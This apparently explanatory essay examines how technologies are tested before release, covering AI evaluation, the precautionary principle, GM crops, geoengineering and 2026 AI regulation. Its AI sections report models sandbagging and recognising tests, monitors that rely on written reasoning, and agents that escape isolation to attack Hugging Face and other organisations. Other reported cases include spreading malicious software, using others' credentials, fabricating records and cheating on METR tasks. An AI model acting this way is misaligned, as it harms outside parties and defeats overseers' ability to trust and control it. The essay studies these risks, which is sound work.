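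A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that the model has done so unprompted.

#### What testers can do about it

Anthropic has made its tests more realistic by starting from real internal transcripts, but does not expect this to be enough. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It therefore also uses other arguments for safety.

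Researchers with access to a model's internals can also reduce its recognition of tests and see what changes. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered the internal activity of a model called QwQ while it answered harmful requests. QwQ normally showed awareness of a test in 22.9% of cases, and the alterations reduced this to zero or raised it to 54.7%. The method is promising because it keeps the task the same, but a model may still detect a test after it stops mentioning it.

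Volkswagen's critics could compare tests with real use more easily, because an instrument in the exhaust pipe measures the same gas in the laboratory and on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor the model in use. OpenAI does this for all of GPT-6 Astra's external work with tools, but its monitors partly depend on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's did. Monitors that check only the model's actions avoid that problem, but they may not detect a harmful plan until the model has begun to carry it out.

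### Abilities with no past record

Even if a model never detected that it was being tested, it could still surprise its developer by doing something no earlier model could do. In September 2026, OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to the model's system card. Records of people chatting with an earlier model are little help in predicting how an agent behaves when it works continuously.

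Longer work also gives rare mistakes more chances to happen. Suppose an agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making an unauthorised change with each action. It will make at least one in about 0.5% of tasks with 50 actions and 39% of tasks with 5,000. The real increase could be larger or smaller, because an agent on its 4,000th action may be in a situation that short tasks never produce.

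OpenAI encountered this problem with an unreleased model that could work on its own for long periods. The company used the model internally, found that it sometimes acted against its instructions, and took it offline to build better safeguards. OpenAI then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were minor. Simulation let OpenAI test the safeguards safely on cases found through live use, but it provided little evidence about failures that had not yet occurred.

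A model can also become too capable for a test to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, estimates the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Its tasks take people from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is an extrapolation far beyond the longest task, and METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

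Old data can still reveal when a new model handles familiar work differently. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran a simulation that replayed past work with the new model, and found that it overstepped users' wishes far more often than GPT-5.5. In about 1 in 400 simulated coding tasks, the new model did something that a reasonable user would not have expected and would have strongly objected to.

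For unfamiliar work, developers have to look for failures more actively. OpenAI uses "auditor" agents, which change a model's task and surroundings and adapt their next attempt to what it does. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. This kind of search can reach situations that no user has yet created, but like other tests built from difficult cases, it cannot measure how often the failures will happen in use.

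thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argues that learning from each release works if developers use a failure to find its underlying cause, and becomes dangerous if they only patch one symptom after another. If a developer trains a model until it passes a test based on last month's incident, that test has become calibration, as the hydrologists' held-back data did, and the developer needs a new one.

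### Tests that reached real organisations

An AI agent can cause harm outside its test, unlike a heat-shield sample in a test chamber or a virtual patient. The agent runs on real computers, and if its isolation fails, it can act on other people's systems, as happened several times in 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

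The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a milder case. An agent that had to list large lakes and cite a web page for its answer could not provide the citation, so it put its own answer on the internet and cited that.

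Once a simulated test exposes outsiders to its effects, it becomes a live trial without their consent. The patients in Medtronic's pacemaker trial had agreed to take part and were monitored by doctors, whereas Hugging Face's staff and customers did not know there was a trial.

These leaks are also hard to interpret as evidence about ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a cybersecurity test, and METR thought they were after the test's scoring system. A customer's agent would have no such system to investigate. But customers also set difficult goals and measure success, so it would be rash to dismiss the attack as a product of the test.

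Isolating an AI agent makes its test environment less realistic. An agent connected to the real internet may harm people outside the test, but if the internet is simulated, the agent may detect the difference. Testers can sensibly start with complete isolation and made-up tool responses, then add real connections one at a time as the agent passes. The early tests will be less realistic, but failures in them will do less damage.

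OpenAI now isolates these models more strictly, monitors everything they do with tools, and alerts people who can stop a run. A new model must now pass alignment tests before anyone in the company uses it, and then goes through a period of restricted internal use.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised what the test was for. In September, OpenAI amended the system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

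### What people achieve with a model's help

Most of the tests described so far examine what a model does, but some decisions depend on what a person can do with its help. A model might answer expert biology questions perfectly and still be of little use to a beginner who cannot tell why her cells have died.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use mid-2025 language models or one that had only the ordinary internet. Both groups attempted a series of practical tasks that could have harmful as well as beneficial uses. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

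Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory procedures, so anyone relying on those scores might have expected the AI group to do much better. But the result is too imprecise to show that the models gave no help. Only 4 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 6 percentage points, which would have nearly doubled the completion rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

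The trial's result is a baseline for newer models, which could help novices more. A model that can diagnose a problem from a photograph might help a great deal if the novices failed because they could not work out what had gone wrong, but better written advice may not help much if they mainly lacked hands-on practice. The completion rates do not show which explanation is right. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the experiment with the new model, preferably with more people, since so few completed the sequence.

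#### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's trial of experienced programmers also had an unexpected result. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use early-2025 AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

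So a survey of users would have got the direction of the effect wrong. A test of the model alone might have got it wrong too, because it would leave out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, and correcting the result. But the trial covered 16 experts working on code they knew well, with tools that soon became outdated.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that tasks now took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new developers 4% less. The ranges for both estimates extend to 9% more time, so neither rules out a slowdown. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

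Developers had become too attached to AI for the experiment to work well. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and saves nothing on the rest. If she submits only the tasks on which it saves nothing, the trial will measure no benefit, although AI is saving her a quarter of her time.

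A company therefore cannot learn from the first trial how useful a 2026 model is, and the second gives only a rough indication of the direction of change. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that participants cannot select. Fixed tasks would remove one bias but make the trial less realistic, because people would no longer be doing their own work. Any trial also takes months, and the developers may replace the model in that time.

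### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives a developer some live evidence without exposing everyone at once. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, it said it wanted to learn whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, only users approved by the White House had access at first. These users can show whether the safeguards interfere with normal work, but they are a poor sample for studying misuse because they are unlikely to include people with bad intentions.

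Staged release works best for harms that are fairly common, appear quickly and are easy to trace to the model. If 10,000 people use a model and none suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the risk is no more than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model could still harm 30,000 of 100 million users. Each larger stage can reveal rarer harms if someone is looking for them, but this helps only if the developer is willing to stop the release.

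In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. Many users had noticed, and the company could restore the previous version. The opinion piece *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* alleges that, even after the withdrawal, the model contributed to users' delusions and suicides. This is much harder to establish than the flattery was, because the harm would have developed over weeks or months of private conversation, and some of the people affected would have been ill anyway.

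A delayed harm can go undetected through every stage of a gradual release. If a developer doubles the number of users each month and a harm takes six months to appear, 64 times as many people will be using the model by the time the first cases appear. The developer could wait six months between stages, but it would have to suspect beforehand that the harm could be delayed, and its competitors might not wait.

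When a harm is irreversible, the first case seen in live use may be the disaster the developer wanted to prevent. Suppose one user in a million would use a model to carry out a catastrophic attack. A first stage of release with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, and if it does, the developer learns of the danger only through the attack itself. Starting with a small group therefore delays the danger but doesn't measure it. Some releases also can't be reversed, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy.

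Harms spread across society may not exist while a model has few users. Suppose AI tools lead companies to hire fewer beginners. If 1% of companies have the tools, the rejected applicants will find jobs at the other 99%, and a study at that stage will find almost no effect on employment. When every company has the tools, the applicants have nowhere else to go. A developer could reveal some of these effects by releasing the model in one country first and comparing that country with its neighbours. But people in the neighbouring countries could still read the model's output and buy software written with it, and they would probably be using a competitor's model.

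## Precaution: how much evidence is required, and from whom

A developer can simulate a technology, test it on the ground and release it to a few thousand people, and still not know whether it is safe for everyone. Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and, if it isn't, who must produce more. Many laws base these decisions on some version of the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. The definitions differ mainly in how serious a threat must be to justify a restriction, how much evidence is needed to lift it, and who must supply that evidence.

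### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not require a ban, since a ban may not be cost-effective, and it does not specify who has to prove what.

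The main argument for weak precaution is that proof of harm often comes too late. OECD's *The PP and innovation* cites the European Environment Agency's review of past cases. In most of them, the harm had spread to more people and ecosystems before there was strong evidence of its cause.

The usual standard of proof in science also ignores the consequences of a mistake. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, whether they are studying a new shampoo or a new reactor. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes, describes two institutions that do consider the consequences. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients so that they miss very few real ones, and courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that they convict very few innocent ones. A regulator reading a simulation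 report has to make a similar choice about which mistake to avoid.

In 2000, the European Commission set out how it would apply the precautionary principle. Measures should be proportionate, be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as evidence improves. They should also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. For products that need approval before sale, such as drugs and pesticides, the company seeking approval is normally responsible.

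Thirty-two scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. They called for precaution against any threat to health or the environment, did not mention costs, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Some environmentalists go further and would forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Neither a simulation nor a live trial can show that. By the rule of three, even a million harmless uses are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in a million.

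There is a good case for making developers prove that their technology is safe, since they know the most about it, profit from it, and can pay for tests. If the public had to prove harm, a company could protect itself by not looking for any. But regulators would still have to decide how much evidence to require from developers, which could range from one bench test to enough to make safety nearly certain.

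In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) want near-certainty of safety only where an activity could cause severe harm to health in general or to the environment globally. Their concern is ruin, a loss so complete that nobody can recover from it. If a civilisation takes a gamble every year that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, however much it gains from each gamble. Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin, because the harm may be infinite.

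If a precautionary rule treats ruin as an infinite loss, a far-fetched scenario counts as much as a well-supported one, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Regulators who adopt the rule still have to decide how much evidence makes a suspicion plausible enough to trigger it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an essay on law and technology, takes the opposite position, arguing that innovation should proceed "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm", partly because nobody can count the benefits of an invention that a rule prevented. This default works well for harms that start small and can be reversed, but when harm is irreversible, the first proof of it may be a disaster that cannot be undone.

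### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle contradicts itself because every option carries risks. A nuclear plant might melt down, so the principle forbids it. Without the plant, a country may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the principle forbids that too. Leaving people without electricity is also dangerous. A regulator who applied the principle consistently could not permit anything, including doing nothing.

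The OECD makes a similar point by imagining a modern regulator who has to approve the first steam engine. Knowing about global warming, she might refuse, but that would also prevent an immense rise in living standards. She could not calculate the probability of either outcome. The OECD recommends avoiding an all-or-nothing decision. She could authorise small pilots, review the effects regularly, and change the rules as she learned more.

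The philosopher Daniel Steel replies more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what to do about it. The remedy must also be proportionate. For Steel, this means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it, and that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

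If a government bans a nuclear plant because a catastrophe is scientifically plausible, Steel's test requires it to apply the same standard to the coal plant it would build instead. If that standard also forbids the coal plant, the standard cannot justify the switch. The government would have to raise the severity of harm or the strength of evidence needed for a ban until the principle favoured one of the plants.

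This removes the contradiction but makes the principle less decisive than its supporters often want, because two versions may both pass the test and recommend different things. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule against catastrophes, so the two positions are closer in practice than they first appear. Under both, a regulator should compare the dangers of acting and not acting.

### A decision with numbers

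The comparison is easier to see in an example, in which every number is invented. A company has a product with a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, releasing it is worth 100 units to society. If it is harmful, releasing it costs 500. The company has four options:

- *Release now.*
- *Simulate first* and release the product if it passes. The simulation catches 80% of harmful products but wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. The delay costs 10 units.
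- *Run a small trial first* and release the product if it passes. The trial catches 95% of harmful products and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. It costs 15 units, plus 20 in injuries to the participants if the product is harmful.
- *Never release*, which is worth nothing.

Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 units on average. Simulating first is worth:

0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 − 10 = 61

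The same calculation for the trial gives 66, so the trial is slightly better.

Now suppose the harm is irreversible and amounts to a loss of 5,000. The answer then depends on whether the trial can contain the harm. A trial of a toxic paint in one sealed building can contain it, but a trial of a contagious virus in an open town may not. If it doesn't, a harmful product causes the full loss of 5,000 whatever the trial finds.

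| Option | Harm costs 500 | Harm costs 5,000, contained trial | Harm costs 5,000, uncontained trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 40 | −410 | −410 |
| Simulate first | 61 | −29 | −29 |
| Small trial first | 66 | 44 | −430 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A contained trial is much more valuable when a technology's effects are irreversible. If the trial isn't contained, it is the worst option, and simulation is the only way to learn anything before release, though that simulation is not good enough to justify a release.

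The reason is that the two possible mistakes now have very different costs. Wrongly blocking the product loses 100 units and wrongly allowing it loses 5,000. Releasing it makes sense only if the probability of harm is below:

100 / (100 + 5,000) ≈ 2.0%

When the harm is valued at 500, the threshold is 100/600, or about 17%. A product that passes the simulation still has a 2.4% chance of being harmful, so passing is more than enough evidence in this case but slightly too little in the other.

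A simulation can also be too inaccurate to be worth waiting for. In the mild case, the company would do better to release immediately unless the simulation catches at least 38% of harmful products. In the irreversible case, it would do better not to release at all unless the simulation catches at least 86%. An inaccurate simulation is therefore a poor reason to delay a product whose harms are small and reversible, or to release one that could do permanent damage.

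Waiting may still be worthwhile if the evidence is likely to improve. If next year's simulation will catch 95% of harmful products, using it would be worth 46 units even in the irreversible case, minus whatever society loses by waiting a year. A company that holds its product back can still release it later, but it cannot undo irreversible harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this value of keeping options open in a 1974 paper on whether to develop wilderness. That value disappears if nobody is working on a better test.

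These calculations assume that everyone accepts the same numbers, which is rare for a new technology. The company may put the chance of harm at 1% while its critics put it at 30%. A test that both sides trust could bring their estimates closer. If they trust no test, each side will keep its own estimate, and the company will demand immediate release while its critics demand a ban.

The table also includes only the harms that someone has listed. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes an argument for extra caution on this ground. If regulators understand one option well while another depends on "unknown unknowns", and if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look too good. The assumption that most surprises are unpleasant needs support in each case, because a new technology can also have unexpected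 benefits. That assumption seems safer for an intervention in an ecosystem than for a new kind of battery.

### Modified crops: a trial that can grow

The EU's 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms follows a step-by-step principle. A developer begins in a laboratory or greenhouse, then moves to field trials, and may reduce containment or increase scale only if earlier results indicate that this is safe. The developer must supply a risk assessment and keep monitoring the organism after sales begin. The directive also requires satisfactory field testing in ecosystems the organism could affect, so simulation can help plan those tests but cannot replace them.

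British field trials around 2000 showed why precaution can be wise. Researchers split dozens of fields in half, sowing one half with a genetically modified, herbicide-tolerant crop and the other with a conventional variety. Weeds and weed seeds, which insects and birds eat, were scarcer around the modified beet and spring oilseed rape than around the conventional varieties, but more abundant around the modified maize. These differences came from which herbicides farmers could spray and when, not directly from the added gene, so a laboratory study of the plant alone would have missed them.

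Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified organisms could cause ruin because living things reproduce and spread. They therefore consider successful field trials insufficient, and they are right that a small trial cannot reveal a rare disaster. But their conclusion also depends on a plausible way for a crop to cause a global catastrophe, which is hard to find for most crops. Maize, for example, barely survives without farmers. In 2016, the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from genetically modified crops were riskier to human health than conventional foods. They did report that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers, but this is a large harm rather than the kind of ruin Taleb and colleagues describe.

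A *gene drive* is a better candidate. A parent with one copy of a modified gene normally passes it to half of its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If the drive works perfectly, carries no disadvantage and spreads through a population that mates at random, its frequency *q* becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)² in the next generation. A drive that starts at 1% exceeds 99% in nine generations.

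Some researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria. But a field trial may amount to a full release, which puts it in the last column of the table. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by designing drives that fade out after a few generations, and by starting with cage experiments and simulations. They also have to weigh the harm of not acting, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

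### Solar geoengineering: a trial that cannot stay small

Some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argue in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can fully test this without doing it. A small experiment could show whether an aircraft can produce the droplets, but not how they would grow when new gas keeps entering an existing cloud. Their size matters because larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their mass and fall out sooner. The cloud would also spread around the world, so no experimenter could confine it to one region.

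They also point out that the weather would hide the effect of a weak test. In a simple calculation, let the average temperature vary randomly from year to year by σ, and let the spraying cool it by Δ. To tell the cooling from chance, researchers would need to compare about *n* years with spraying and *n* years without, where:

*n* ≈ 8σ² / Δ²

If σ and Δ are both 0.1°C, detection would take 8 years. If the test is a fifth as strong, it would take 200 years. Farmers would care most about regional rainfall, but its response would take longer to detect because it varies much more than global temperature. Robock and colleagues warned that a test large enough to work could disrupt food production.

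Other researchers think they could still learn something about the climate's response from a weaker test that varied the spraying in a regular pattern. But the test would have to run for years and would affect everyone on Earth.

Climate models are therefore the main evidence, and volcanic eruptions are the best check on them. Mount Pinatubo put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the Earth by roughly half a degree for a year or so. But geoengineers would have to keep spraying for decades, so they would be extrapolating beyond what a single eruption can test. A small experiment cannot settle the effects of such prolonged spraying either.

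Both supporters and opponents of geoengineering can invoke precaution. Opponents fear damage from the spraying, including rapid warming if it suddenly stopped, and supporters fear damage from unchecked climate change. Under Steel's consistency test, a standard of evidence low enough to rule out geoengineering because it might be catastrophic must also rule out further large emissions of greenhouse gases. Applied consistently, that standard supports cutting emissions now and improving the models, but not deployment on the present evidence.

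### Who may be exposed, and on what terms

Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 to test equipment for a geoengineering experiment. The flight would have released no particles and posed negligible physical danger, but the organisers called it off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The objectors wanted a say in research that could eventually affect them.

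*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2016) lists sixteen conditions for evaluating experimental technology. The first is that no other reasonable way exists to learn about the risks and benefits, so a developer who could have learned about them by simulation does not meet this condition by testing on the public. Other conditions require the experimenters to contain the risks, scale up deliberately, monitor the results and be able to stop. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it.

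Getting consent from every individual is difficult, and approval by a body that represents them partly makes up for this. For example, a city council can approve a trial of automated buses on behalf of pedestrians. No comparable body can approve a change to the world's climate, and nobody could withdraw from it.

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) borrow three principles from medicine: informed consent, a guarantee that people in a test keep the protection they already had, and public reporting of harm. They do not ask for randomised trials, and they leave open whether the principles should be voluntary or required by law.

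Their examples show that no single rule is enough. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts 689,003 users saw, to test whether moods spread online. Its researchers claimed that users had consented by accepting the site's data policy. Under Millar and Heppner's rule, Facebook would have had to tell users about the experiment and its risks, and let them opt out. That would have been easy, although users who knew the purpose might have reacted differently.

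In 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Consent could not have protected her, because she had no way of knowing that she was part of a test. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it to avoid erratic behaviour. Millar and Heppner compare this to withdrawing a patient's standard treatment in order to try a new drug. Leaving the system on would not have required Herzberg's consent, and an insurance-industry researcher thought it might have prevented the crash.

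To be useful, a rule for reporting crashes has to cover miles driven as well. Millar and Heppner cite 736 crashes and 17 deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems since 2019. Nobody can tell from these counts whether the systems made driving more dangerous without also knowing how far people drove with them on and how often comparable drivers crash without them.

### What AI rules ask for

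#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a developer can build and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with the authorities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that taking part is optional and the plan may include tests under real conditions. Because such tests aren't required, a developer could complete a sandbox entirely in simulation. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave member countries until August 2027 to provide sandboxes.

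A sandbox limits how many people a mistake can affect, which reduces the harm from wrongly allowing the system. It suits a program with one known use, such as reading X-rays. For a general-purpose model, neither the developer nor the authority can list all the uses, so they cannot say how much harm a mistake would do.

The EU AI Act exempts most research done before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that calling a product a "beta" does not exempt it either. Under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, developers of some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, may test them on people outside a regulatory sandbox for six months, with one extension. They need approval for their plan and informed consent from participants, who may withdraw at any time. Developers must also be able to reverse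 or disregard the system's decisions about participants. Police systems can be exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible.

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act permits real-world tests but does not require them, so simulation and laboratory tests can be enough. The EU's rules for automated vehicles are stricter and forbid approval based on simulation alone. The July amendments postponed the Act's testing requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

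#### Review before release

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body to assess the most capable AI models, which it would identify using benchmarks. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, models would have to pass it before being sold in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis modelled the body on the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and hoped to have it running within months. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic head Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened.

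Simulation alone could satisfy Hassabis's proposal, because benchmarks and simulated tasks are most of what a reviewer can run before release. Thirty days is long enough to run millions of simulated conversations, but too short to find a harm that takes six months to develop or to run a proper trial of what novices can do with a model's help.

In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed the idea of testing AI for safety before release. He has long argued for independent testing, perhaps along the lines of the FDA's review of drugs. A reader replied that if the testing body published its tests in advance, developers would train models to recognise them, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. Secret tests would avoid this, but the public would have to trust whoever ran them.

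Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences. It calls for classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). These tests can be run entirely on simulated targets, but they cover only one kind of danger. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

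Before Trump signed his executive order on voluntary model submissions, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not real oversight. She contrasted AI with drugs, which companies must test under FDA rules. Drug companies also run and pay for their own trials, so the main difference is who sets the standard and who can refuse approval. On that point, the developers agreed with Hatheway rather than the government. OpenAI called for compulsory tests by a federal centre on the day Trump signed the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, which noted that such rules would also favour large companies.

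In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. This accord is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor can usefully check how a company ran its simulations, but the accord does not oblige the company to run any particular test.

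#### State law and the bills in Congress

California's Senate Bill 53 makes more of this compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, with evidence, so that public bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A company may rely on simulated tests if it explains them, but it must also report serious incidents, and no simulation can substitute for those reports. This is close to weak precaution, because California acts before the science is settled, but mainly by requiring more evidence.

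Federal bills would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Under such a duty, courts usually decide afterwards how much testing was reasonable. A developer could cite a good simulation in its defense, but a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have run a trial if one was feasible.

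The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and a revision announced in November would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Simulated tests could supply much of the material for an audit, but the incident reports would have to come from real use. The bill's sponsor had not yet published the new text, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

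The AI Kill Switch Act relies almost entirely on evidence from live systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a serious incident within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow or shut down the system. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill as written would probably not have covered that attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.
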